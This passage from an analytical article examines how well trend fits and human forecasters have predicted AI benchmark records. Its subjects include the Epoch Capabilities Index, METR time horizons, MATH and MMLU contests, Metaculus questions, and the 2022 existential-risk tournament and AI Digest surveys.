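| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.63 | −0.4 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.06 | +1.4 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.51 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.29 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.06 | −1.0 |
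| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.07 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.22 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.55 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.71 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.48 | +0.5 |

The line starts at 137.3 and rises by 14.2 points a year, so it reaches 169.9 on 31 December 2026. The 13 data points have enough scatter to calculate an interval. Epoch AI refitted the line to 500 resampled versions of the index to capture the uncertainty in the scores, then added the usual scatter of models around the line. The 90% interval for the end of 2026 runs from 166.2 to 176.3, extending further above the line than below it.

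That interval is for a new record-setting model released on the date in question. Forecasters are more often asked for the record standing on that date. Given the gaps between releases in the table, the standing record on a random day is about 32 days old. The trend rises 1.3 points in that time, so the baseline should be 1.3 points lower. The gap was somewhat wider in mid-August 2026, when the trend line was 2 points above the standing record in the data, set by Claude Fable 5 in June.

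The choice of window matters here too. The next table applies the same method to later starting dates.

| Records used | Points per year | Forecast for 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All 13, from September 2024 | 14.2 | 169.9 |
| Last seven, from October 2025 | 18.3 | 173.5 |
| Last six, from November 2025 | 17.4 | 172.7 |

Starting in October 2025 slightly exaggerates the speed-up, because GPT-5 Pro is further below the trend line than any other record. But the pace without GPT-5 Pro is still faster than the pace over the full series.

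The speed-up may well be real. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI is speeding up the company's AI research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot easily check this estimate, since METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A forecaster who doesn't want to choose between the windows could average the two baselines, 170 and 173.

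### METR's time horizon

METR measures AI models' ability by human working time. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by paying professionals to attempt it, and then tests the models on the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

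Time horizons have grown exponentially, so forecasters fit the straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and describe the slope as a doubling time. If a horizon is h₀ today and doubles every D months, then after t months it is

h₀ × 2^(t/D)

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, which METR then estimated was doubling about every seven months over the long run. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, but 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's first report had already noted a possible speed-up in 2024, but according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, that finding relied on only six models. Results from a revised set of tasks in early 2026 supported the speed-up, with growth of roughly ten times a year.

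The latest estimate is in METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

A 40-hour horizon grows to about 130 hours in a year if it doubles every seven months, and to about 400 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months. Forecasts based on the whole history and on the recent trend therefore differ by a factor of three after a year.

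METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained and easy to mark. METR therefore cautions that a horizon of eight hours does not mean a model can do a day of an experienced employee's work. The horizon also does not measure how long a model can run unattended. METR adds that its published list is not a complete record of the most capable models, which makes it harder to use for forecasting the state of the art.

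Long horizons are also hard to measure. In May 2026 METR warned that horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and the November update added longer ones. *How to game the METR plot* similarly criticizes early results for having only 14 tasks in the most important range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR gave it a horizon of 59 minutes because the model failed every task in the next range up.

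The slope of METR's time horizon trend appears to be more trustworthy than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is a little over four months of progress at the current pace. ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias in the slope, which would arise if METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people.

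Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily outside that range. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the past growth came from this easier range, which is a reason to rely on more recent models when fitting the trend.

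The shape of the curve is also uncertain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to the data that METR released in early 2026. The curves fit the past data equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR prefers the plain exponential because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and because small changes in the data can greatly change the ceiling of an S-shaped curve fitted only to its early part. The second problem also affects benchmarks scored as percentages. Early scores are very weak evidence of a benchmark's ceiling, so the ceiling should be estimated by checking the benchmark's questions.

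### Tests on later scores

A curve that fits past scores well may still forecast badly, so the more useful tests fit a curve to early data and compare its predictions with later results. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested eight curves, from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It used four measures of ability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff, used it to predict later results, then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated the test. It judged the curves mainly on their errors over the six months after each cutoff.

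A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best on the first three measures, while the single straight line did best on WeirdML. Several accelerating curves did almost as well as the pair of lines, so the test could not establish exactly how fast ability was growing.

Epoch AI fitted the pair of lines knowing that reasoning models marked the break between them. Someone forecasting in 2024 would have had to guess that the first few reasoning models were the start of a new trend. The published ECI scores show how much that guess mattered. Each row below uses a straight line, fitted only to the records up to a certain date, to predict the record some months later.

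| Records used | Target date | Forecast | Actual record | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five, March 2023 to June 2024 | 20 June 2025 | 131.0 | 147.5 | +16.5 |
| Ten, March 2023 to June 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 157.5 | 162.5 | +5.0 |
| Five, September 2024 to June 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 162.6 | 162.5 | −0.1 |
| Seven, September 2024 to October 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 160.1 | 162.5 | +2.4 |

The first forecast missed by more than a year's progress at the later pace, because it was made just before reasoning models arrived. Including models from before 2023, which the data leave out, would have made its trend line steeper. The third forecast, also made from five records and about a year ahead, was almost exactly right. This was partly luck, since the fourth used two more records and a shorter horizon but did worse, because GPT-5 Pro's weak result had pulled its trend line down.

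All four errors are approximate, because the scores come from the September 2026 version of the index and a forecaster at the time would have seen slightly different ones. They are still a fair guide. While a trend lasts, a year-ahead forecast may miss by up to 5 points, or about four months of progress. When the trend breaks, as it also did on the MATH benchmark in 2022, the miss can be several times as large.

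Time horizons give a similar picture. In November 2025, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. A year later it was roughly 40 hours, if a working week is taken literally. The doubling times that ryan_greenblatt had published in August 2025 would have given these forecasts:

| Doubling time | Period it came from | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Long run | 17 hours |
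| 185 days | 2024 | 20 hours |
| 135 days | 2025 | 33 hours |

The shortest window was the most accurate, as it was for the ECI. The long-run figure was less than half the actual value.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, recorded both a baseline forecast and her adjustment to it. In January 2026 she calculated that the earlier trend implied a horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median forecast to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains why even 24 hours looked too low by March. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a model released in February, although the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon at the end of the year is around 40 hours, the right adjustment was one doubling, and Cotra made about a quarter of one.

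Recent data also gave better forecasts when the models being tested stayed the same. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) forecast the accuracy of 19 unchanged language models on newer questions from 12 data sets. Using the latest score instead of the average of all past scores reduced the mean absolute error by about a third with yearly data and about a fifth with monthly data. With monthly data, every method they tried that modelled the path of the scores reduced the error further. These error figures don't carry over to record scores, which rise because new models replace old ones, but the study does support giving recent results more weight.

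### The room for an adjustment

For a benchmark scored as a percentage, the baseline's error in percentage points depends on how high the score is. The SWE-bench forecast was 0.3 logits too high. The same error would have been about 8 percentage points for a forecast near 50%, but less than 2 points for one near 95%. A 5-point adjustment could therefore be modest when systems score around 50% and far too large when they score around 95%.

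In the SWE-bench example, the typical error over five months is about 5 points. With an error of that size, an adjustment of more than 10 points, which is twice the error, would make the forecast less accurate even if it were in the right direction. A forecaster who adjusts by that much is in effect predicting a break in the trend, and needs evidence strong enough to support that prediction.

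## Forecasts of the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, 2021 to 2025

In 2021, forecasters had almost no past scores to fit a trend to for two new AI benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. MATH consists of high-school competition problems without answer choices. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. That summer, the record scores were 6.9% on MATH and about 49% on MMLU.

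### The Hypermind contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had released MATH, commissioned a contest from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The contest ran from August to the end of September 2021. Entrants predicted the state of the art on MATH, MMLU and two vision benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The vision benchmarks were Something Something v2, which tests whether systems recognise what is happening in videos, and adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether they can classify pictures altered to fool them.

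Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes over the four years, with more awarded in the later ones. Steinhardt counted 60 to 70 participants, so the average payment was about $80 per benchmark. The 2022 ranking seems to have covered more people, because Eli Lifland reports in *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022* that he finished 70th of 146. Lifland also noticed that entrants hardly discussed the questions. The prize pool was fixed, so explaining a good forecast helped competitors.

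Hypermind gave entrants no baseline forecast. One participant recalled that the site plotted the current record, and suspected that the plot drew poorly informed entrants' forecasts towards that record. Entrants submitted a full probability distribution, but the site limited how wide they could make it.

The table compares the crowd's central forecasts for 30 June 2022 with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Result minus forecast |
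|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results were both outside the crowd's 90% intervals. Only scores on the benchmark of altered pictures rose more slowly than forecasters had expected. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI systems were gaining capability faster than robustness, though a single benchmark over one year is weak evidence for that.

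The 50.3% on MATH came from Minerva, a language model that Google built by further training its earlier model PaLM on technical writing and mathematical web pages. Minerva wrote out its reasoning step by step. It also attempted each problem many times and gave the most common answer, which added almost 17 points. Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the date the forecasts were for. The record had been about 7% the day before. If the forecasts had been for that day, the no-change forecast would have been almost exactly right and the crowd would have looked slightly too optimistic.

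The forecast was poor despite that coincidence, because the crowd's figures for later years were also far too low. The crowd had predicted 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. In logits, these figures and the 12.7% for 2022 lie close to a straight line that rises by about 0.7 a year. Minerva reached roughly the 2025 figure three years early. In 2021, Steinhardt had been surprised that anyone expected more than 50% by 2025, and suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have predicted less than the crowd did.

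The small prizes and the limit on width may have made the forecasts worse, but they cannot explain the miss on MATH. Lifland thought there was a 40% chance that, without the limit, the MMLU result would have fallen within Lifland's 90% interval, but was fairly sure that the MATH result would still have been above the 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and an interest in AI, to forecast the MATH record in 2026. The group used software that allowed any distribution, and still gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by then.

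### A trend fit with one or two scores

The MATH record had only one score, too few to fit a trend, so the only baseline available from past scores was the no-change forecast of 6.9%. Relative to that baseline, the crowd adjusted upward by 5.8 points, only 13% of the 43.4 points needed to match the actual score.

MMLU had two usable scores, 43.9% for GPT-3 and 48.9% for UnifiedQA. The benchmark's leaderboard dates them to 22 July and 7 October 2020. These are presumably the dates of the models' papers, since MMLU came out in January 2021. A forecaster could use those dates, or could date the second score to the end of August 2021, when the record was still 48.9%. The next table shows the line fitted to the logits for each choice of dates.

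| Date given to the 48.9% score | Trend fit for 30 June 2022 | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2020 | 83% | −16 |
| 31 August 2021 | 53% | +15 |

The same two scores give baselines 30 points apart. Averaging the baselines gives 68%, almost exactly the 67.5% that DeepMind's Chinchilla model had reached, but this is luck. The leaderboard also lists a version of GPT-3 with extra training at 53.9%, dated July 2020. A forecaster who counted that version would have seen no rise in the record. The crowd's 57.1% was more accurate than either trend fit, and it is hard to fault forecasters for ignoring a trend this uncertain.

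When a benchmark has so few scores, the history of other benchmarks is probably a better guide. One commenter on the results suggested looking at how fast scores had risen after each benchmark's release, and gave the example of LAMBADA, a language test on which the record rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who knew of a few such cases would not necessarily have predicted 50% on MATH, but would have had good reason to give it more than a tiny probability. The commenter admitted making this argument after the fact.

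### Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023

After the first results, Steinhardt made his own forecasts for 30 June 2023. A crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, answered the same questions. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* reused Hypermind's rules, which excluded systems trained specifically on MMLU data.

Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, describes a one-hour exercise with his research group. For MATH, they began with the rise in the record score from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022. If the record kept gaining the same number of points each month, it would reach 83% by June 2023. (Steinhardt put it at 85%, apparently because he counted the interval as 15 months instead of nearly 16.) Extending a line through the logits of the same two scores to that date gives 88%.

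The group then looked at other benchmarks, where progress had often slowed after a huge early gain. Steinhardt guessed that progress would continue at 60% of its earlier pace, which gave a forecast of 71%.

They also estimated how much each likely improvement would add to Minerva's score. The estimates in the table are in percentage points. The last column draws on Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), which reviews the forecasts.

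| Possible improvement | Estimate in July 2022 | What happened by June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A better way than majority vote to pick among many answers | 8, possibly up to 25 | Added about 10, but broke the rules on training data |
| Training on more mathematics | About 5 | The new record system used much less than Minerva |
| A better-trained base model | About 4 | Happened, with GPT-4 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | Happened, and may have added about 8 |
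| A larger base model | About 2 | Probably happened, with GPT-4 |

Steinhardt's median for the total gain was 21 points, which also gave 71%. This assumed that some large organisation tried to improve the score, so he also estimated the chance that nobody would. He counted six record-setting language-model papers since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at that rate, the chance of none in a year is e^−1.7, or 18%. By the same method, he put the chance of no major paper on mathematics at 33%. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 6%. Steinhardt raised this to 12% because slow years in the two areas would probably coincide, and because a new model's developers might not test it on MATH.

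Steinhardt combined these estimates into a median of 71%, then raised it to 73% because the Metaculus median was 74%. The actual result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. Adjusting towards the Metaculus median increased his error from 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

Steinhardt's forecast of 73% was more accurate than the reasoning behind it. He overlooked that larger models usually also train on more data, and he did not consider that the next record system might have less mathematical training than Minerva. These mistakes partly cancelled out. The question's rules also brought the result closer to his forecast. With the better method of picking answers, the OpenAI system would have scored about 80%, and his forecast would have been roughly as far from the result as the 88% trend fit.

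On MMLU, Steinhardt had extra information that a line through the records would have missed. Chinchilla held the record with 67.5% and scored 54.9% on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the 57. Minerva scored 75.0% on those subjects. A system that matched the better of the two everywhere would gain

(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

and score 74.2%. Nobody had built one, and Steinhardt gave it about a 65% chance of happening within the year, but the calculation shows that existing methods were already good enough to beat the record. He added an allowance for further progress at three-quarters of the past rate and settled on a median of 82%. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%, at his 66th percentile.

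### How the forecasts for 2023 compared

The trend fits in the next table use the logits of the two MATH scores and of four MMLU scores from July 2020 to March 2022.

| Forecast for 30 June 2023 | MATH | MMLU | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | 67.5% | 19.1 |
| Trend fit | 88% | 79% | 13.0 |
| Hypermind median in July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% | 9.7 |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% | 3.9 |
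| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% | – |

Steinhardt adjusted the MATH trend fit down by 15 points and the MMLU one up by 3, and both adjustments improved the forecasts. He based the MATH adjustment on evidence from other benchmarks that early jumps tend not to repeat, and the MMLU adjustment partly on Minerva's results in science subjects. But these are only two questions, and Steinhardt was also the judge of any unclear result on MATH, an arrangement he admitted was "a bit sketchy".

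The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were very close to Steinhardt's, and he rated them slightly better than his own because they were a little higher on MMLU. Hypermind's final distribution was, by his reading, closer on MATH, but the MMLU result was far outside its range for the second year running. Its median MMLU forecast of 72.5% was below what Chinchilla and Minerva combined would have scored. Steinhardt had pointed this out publicly a month before Hypermind's forecasts closed in August 2022.

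Hypermind's entrants may have been less well informed, or some of the forecasts may have been left over from the year before, a possibility a reader asked Steinhardt about. Another participant had seen GPT-4's MMLU score many months before the public and declined to forecast that question. The score was the most useful extra information, but the few people who knew it were bound to keep it secret.

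### The MATH record by 2025

In December 2021, Matthew Barnett posted a separate Metaculus question about the highest MATH score that would be reached by the start of 2025 (Barnett, 2021, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*). It resolved at 94.8%. Since a record cannot fall, Hypermind's 2021 forecast of 52% for June 2025 was too low by about 43 points or more, setting aside small differences in the rules.

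In July 2022, the Metaculus crowd's median forecasts for MATH were 83% in mid-2024 and 88% in mid-2025, which implies about 86% at the start of 2025. A linear trend fitted to the logits of the two scores then available gives 99.3% for the same date. The trend was closer in percentage points, missing by 4.5 against about 9 for the crowd, but the crowd was closer in logits, missing by 1.1 against 2.1. Percentage points understate the trend's error, because it implied that the best system would get fewer than one problem in a hundred wrong, when that system still got about five wrong.

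From Minerva's result to the start of 2025, the logit rose at 58% of its earlier pace. Steinhardt had guessed 60%, though his guess was about percentage points and only one year ahead.

### Bias in Metaculus's AI forecasts

MATH and MMLU might have been unusual, so a wider set of benchmarks is useful. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Open Philanthropy's analysis used the Metaculus crowd's combined forecast when each question closed, typically between four months and two years before the answer was known.

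To measure bias, the analysis calculated, for each question, the share of probability that the crowd had placed below the actual result, counting faster progress as higher. A result at the crowd's median gives a share of 50%. Over many questions, the shares for an unbiased and well-calibrated crowd should be spread evenly from 0% to 100%. A cluster of shares near 100% means the crowd expected too little progress.

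Open Philanthropy found no overall bias across all 69 questions, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing measures and the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic measures, though that could be chance.

The set includes 32 benchmark questions. Sixteen of the results were in the top quarter of the crowd's distribution, compared with about eight expected for an unbiased crowd, and five were in the bottom quarter. Since the questions cover only 13 benchmarks and indices, most of them at two or three dates, they are much weaker evidence than 32 unrelated questions would be.

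Some individual questions show how the errors arose.

| Benchmark | Target date | Middle half of the forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-Context (labelling parts of images) | June 2021 | 58.94–59.01 | 60.50 |
| COCO (detecting objects) | January 2022 | 57.59–62.07 | 63.30 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | February 2023 | 91.35–92.53 | 90.94 |
| WikiSQL (writing database queries) | February 2023 | 90.52–92.72 | 87.80 |

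On PASCAL-Context, the crowd gave a 50% chance to a range less than a tenth of a point wide. The analyst's notes suggest that forecasters moved their predictions towards the current record as months passed without a new one, then missed a gain that was unsurprising given the trend of the past several years. A trend fit would probably have done better. On SQuAD and WikiSQL, the crowd expected further gains, but both records were the same in February 2023 as in June 2021, so a no-change forecast made in June 2021 would have been exactly right. Researchers may have lost interest in those benchmarks, which a trend fit to past records would not account for.

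The crowd also went wrong on other measures by following trends. It expected 9,581 new preprints on language processing in the year to January 2022, but researchers posted 8,066. According to the analyst, forecasters assumed exponential growth would continue. The largest misses were on graphics chip performance per dollar, after a shortage pushed prices up.

The crowd's accuracy was also poor by Metaculus's standards. Its forecasts averaged 0.70 on the site's logarithmic score, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions. Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero. Neither longer horizons nor fewer forecasters significantly reduced the score, although every question had at least 25 forecasters.

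### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs ForecastBench, held a much larger contest from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it had 169 participants, made up of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions online with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. On some questions, they also rewarded participants for predicting their peers' forecasts.

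*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views on the risks to humanity. The superforecasters did change their forecasts of MATH. In the first stage, around July, they put only a 5% chance on a score above 55% in 2024, although Minerva had just reached 50.3%. Steinhardt thinks they had not taken Minerva into account, perhaps because they had run out of time. By the final stage, they had raised their forecasts considerably. One participant cited the Hypermind results as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

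The final forecasts were still too low. The next table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group assigned to what happened. QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
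| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The three benchmark figures are presumably the probabilities of a score at least as high as the real one. An unbiased group would average about 50% over many such questions, since half the results should be above its median. The superforecasters were well below 50% on all three benchmarks, as were the experts on MATH and MMLU, but the experts were only slightly below it on QuALITY. The three benchmarks are not independent, however, because one strong language model can set records on all of them.

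The experts had no such advantage across the tournament as a whole. On the 38 of its 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025, the superforecasters and the experts answering within their own field were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be chance. A sample of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

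### The tournament's two simple rules

The institute also compared the participants with two fixed rules, a no-change forecast and an extension of the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either rule. Taking the participants' median forecast improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

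The institute's summary does not give the number of past years behind each trend or the spread around each rule's central figure. The choice of dates can change a trend considerably, as the MMLU example shows, and a single-number forecast needs a spread before it can be compared fairly with a probability distribution. The summary reports accuracy in standard deviations, which allows scores on percentages, prices and yes-or-no events to be combined.

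Forecasting Research Institute researchers say the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change gets such questions nearly right without any knowledge of the subject. The summary gives the comparison only for all subjects combined, so it does not show whether people forecast AI benchmarks better than simple rules do.

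The no-change rule almost certainly did badly on the benchmark questions. The experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%. If the question ran to the end of that year, when the record was about 95%, their forecast was 15 points too low, and a no-change forecast from Minerva's score was 44 points too low. The logit trend from the previous section, fit from the same date, would have been about 4 points too high, though it may well differ from the institute's rule. A straight line through the raw percentages would have passed 100% around the start of 2024.

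Taking the median improves accuracy when some forecasts are too high and others too low. Most participants' forecasts about AI were too low, so the median could not have solved the problem on these questions.

The superforecasters and experts underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Adjusting all their forecasts toward faster technological progress would therefore have improved the AI forecasts but made the climate forecasts worse.

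## The AI Digest surveys for 2025 and 2026

The superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress. Two years later, a survey attracted respondents who were much more inclined to expect rapid progress. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, report that 421 people answered it between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. They recruited people through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks. Several well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts publicly, which probably brought in some of their followers and may have influenced those followers' answers.

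According to Epoch AI, which helped to analyse the results, 73% of respondents said they had professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would have extremely bad consequences, such as human extinction.

### What respondents saw

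Each question page described a benchmark and gave the current AI record, often with human scores for comparison. Between 345 and 380 people answered each benchmark question.

| Benchmark | Tasks | AI scores shown | Human scores shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 7 open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.39, 0.60, 0.61 | 0.66 (median expert), 1.22 (90th percentile) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 software bugs | 55%, later updated | Below 100% |
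| Cybench | 40 problems from hacking competitions | 35% | 100% (best team on each problem) |
| OSWorld | 369 everyday computer tasks | 12.24%, 22.0%, 24.5% | 72.4% (students) |
| FrontierMath | Several hundred very hard mathematics problems | 1%, 2%, later 24% | None |

RE-Bench gives the supplied starting code a score of 0 and an engineer's reference solution a score of 1, so a system that beats the reference solution scores above 1. The page put the highest score a person could reach in a week at roughly 1.5 to 1.8.

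The text of the pages mentions no fitted curve, and OSWorld was the only benchmark shown with a dated older AI score (12.24% in April 2024). Respondents who wanted a trend fit had to make their own, so the survey did not record what baseline each person started from. We can therefore measure how accurate the forecasts were, but not how far people adjusted a trend.

### The medians against two baselines

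The starting score in the next table is also the no-change forecast. The trend fits are new calculations from scores dated before the survey opened and did not come from the organisers.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Trend fit | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | History too short | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | History too short | 62% | 82% |
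| OSWorld | 24.5% | 58% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | History too short | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks scored as percentages, the median forecasts missed by 10 points on average, and the no-change forecast missed by 40. Using the best figures available by the time the survey closed, some of which respondents didn't have, reduces the no-change forecast's average error to 28 points. The no-change forecast was easy to beat because every record rose a lot that year.

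The trend fit is a better test, but only two benchmarks had enough history for one. For OSWorld, the line runs through the logits of two records, 12.24% in mid-April 2024 and 24.5% on the day the survey opened. This gives a trend forecast of 58%, which would rise to 66% if the second record were dated a month earlier. The survey's median forecast of 60% was therefore slightly better than the 58% trend forecast, but noticeably worse than the 66% one.

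The RE-Bench line is fitted to the scores of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June and October 2024, which METR tested in the same way. The logit calculation also requires a maximum possible score. Epoch AI uses 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven tasks, and the resulting forecast is 1.5. Ceilings from 1.5 to 2.0 give forecasts from 1.3 to 1.6, all above the outcome. The respondents' median forecast of 1.1 was much closer to the outcome. Some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, apparently because they had not considered the ceiling.

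The other three benchmarks were only a few months old. The SWE-bench Verified record rose from 55% to 62% during December 2024. Fitting a line to those two scores would have been unwise, because it would have predicted a score of 98% a year later.

The outcomes are less exact than they look in the table. Gemini 3 Pro's RE-Bench score covers five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks two other models might have scored higher if someone had tested them. The maintainers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the first and last scores come from substantially different tests. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, which doubled the median's error.

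As in the 2022 tournament, the benchmarks were not independent, because the same few companies' models set the records on all five. If each pair of forecast errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average of the five would be about as uncertain as the average of 1.7 unrelated errors (5 divided by 1 + 4 × 0.5). The medians are therefore good evidence that this crowd judged the overall pace of 2025 about right, but much weaker evidence that it would do so in another year.

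More than a third of the answers to the benchmark questions came with an 80% interval. These intervals contained the outcome 87% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, 70% on Cybench and 81% across all five benchmarks. The overall figure is very close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasts, but it depends on only five related outcomes, because all the intervals for a benchmark were checked against the same result.

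General beliefs about AI made little difference to accuracy. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

### The o3 announcement

On 20 December 2024, while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced a reasoning model called o3 and reported a score of about 24% on FrontierMath. The previous best score was 2%. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the ranked forecasters answered before the announcement and 275 after it. Both groups had the same question and target date, and differed mainly in whether they could know about o3.

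Epoch AI reports that the median FrontierMath forecast was around 30% below the outcome before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards. These must be percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues note that o3's score of 24% was already above the earlier median. The outcome was 40.7%, so the median rose from about 11% to about 51%.

With the first figure as a baseline, forecasters adjusted by +40 points, and the perfect adjustment would have been +30. The news cut the error from 30 points to 10, and about three-quarters of the adjustment was worth keeping. Company planners usually do much worse when they raise a forecast. These forecasters also had unusually good information, since the quantity they were forecasting had recently changed by a large amount.

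Respondents did not mechanically extrapolate the jump from 2% to 24%, either. A straight line through the logits of those two scores would have passed 99% by the spring of 2025. Respondents seem to have treated o3 mostly as a change in the level of the record and expected further gains at a more normal pace.

Different people answered at different times, which weakens the comparison. Those who answered in January may have been more careful, or may have heard about the survey later. But a 40-point difference is too large for this to be the main explanation.

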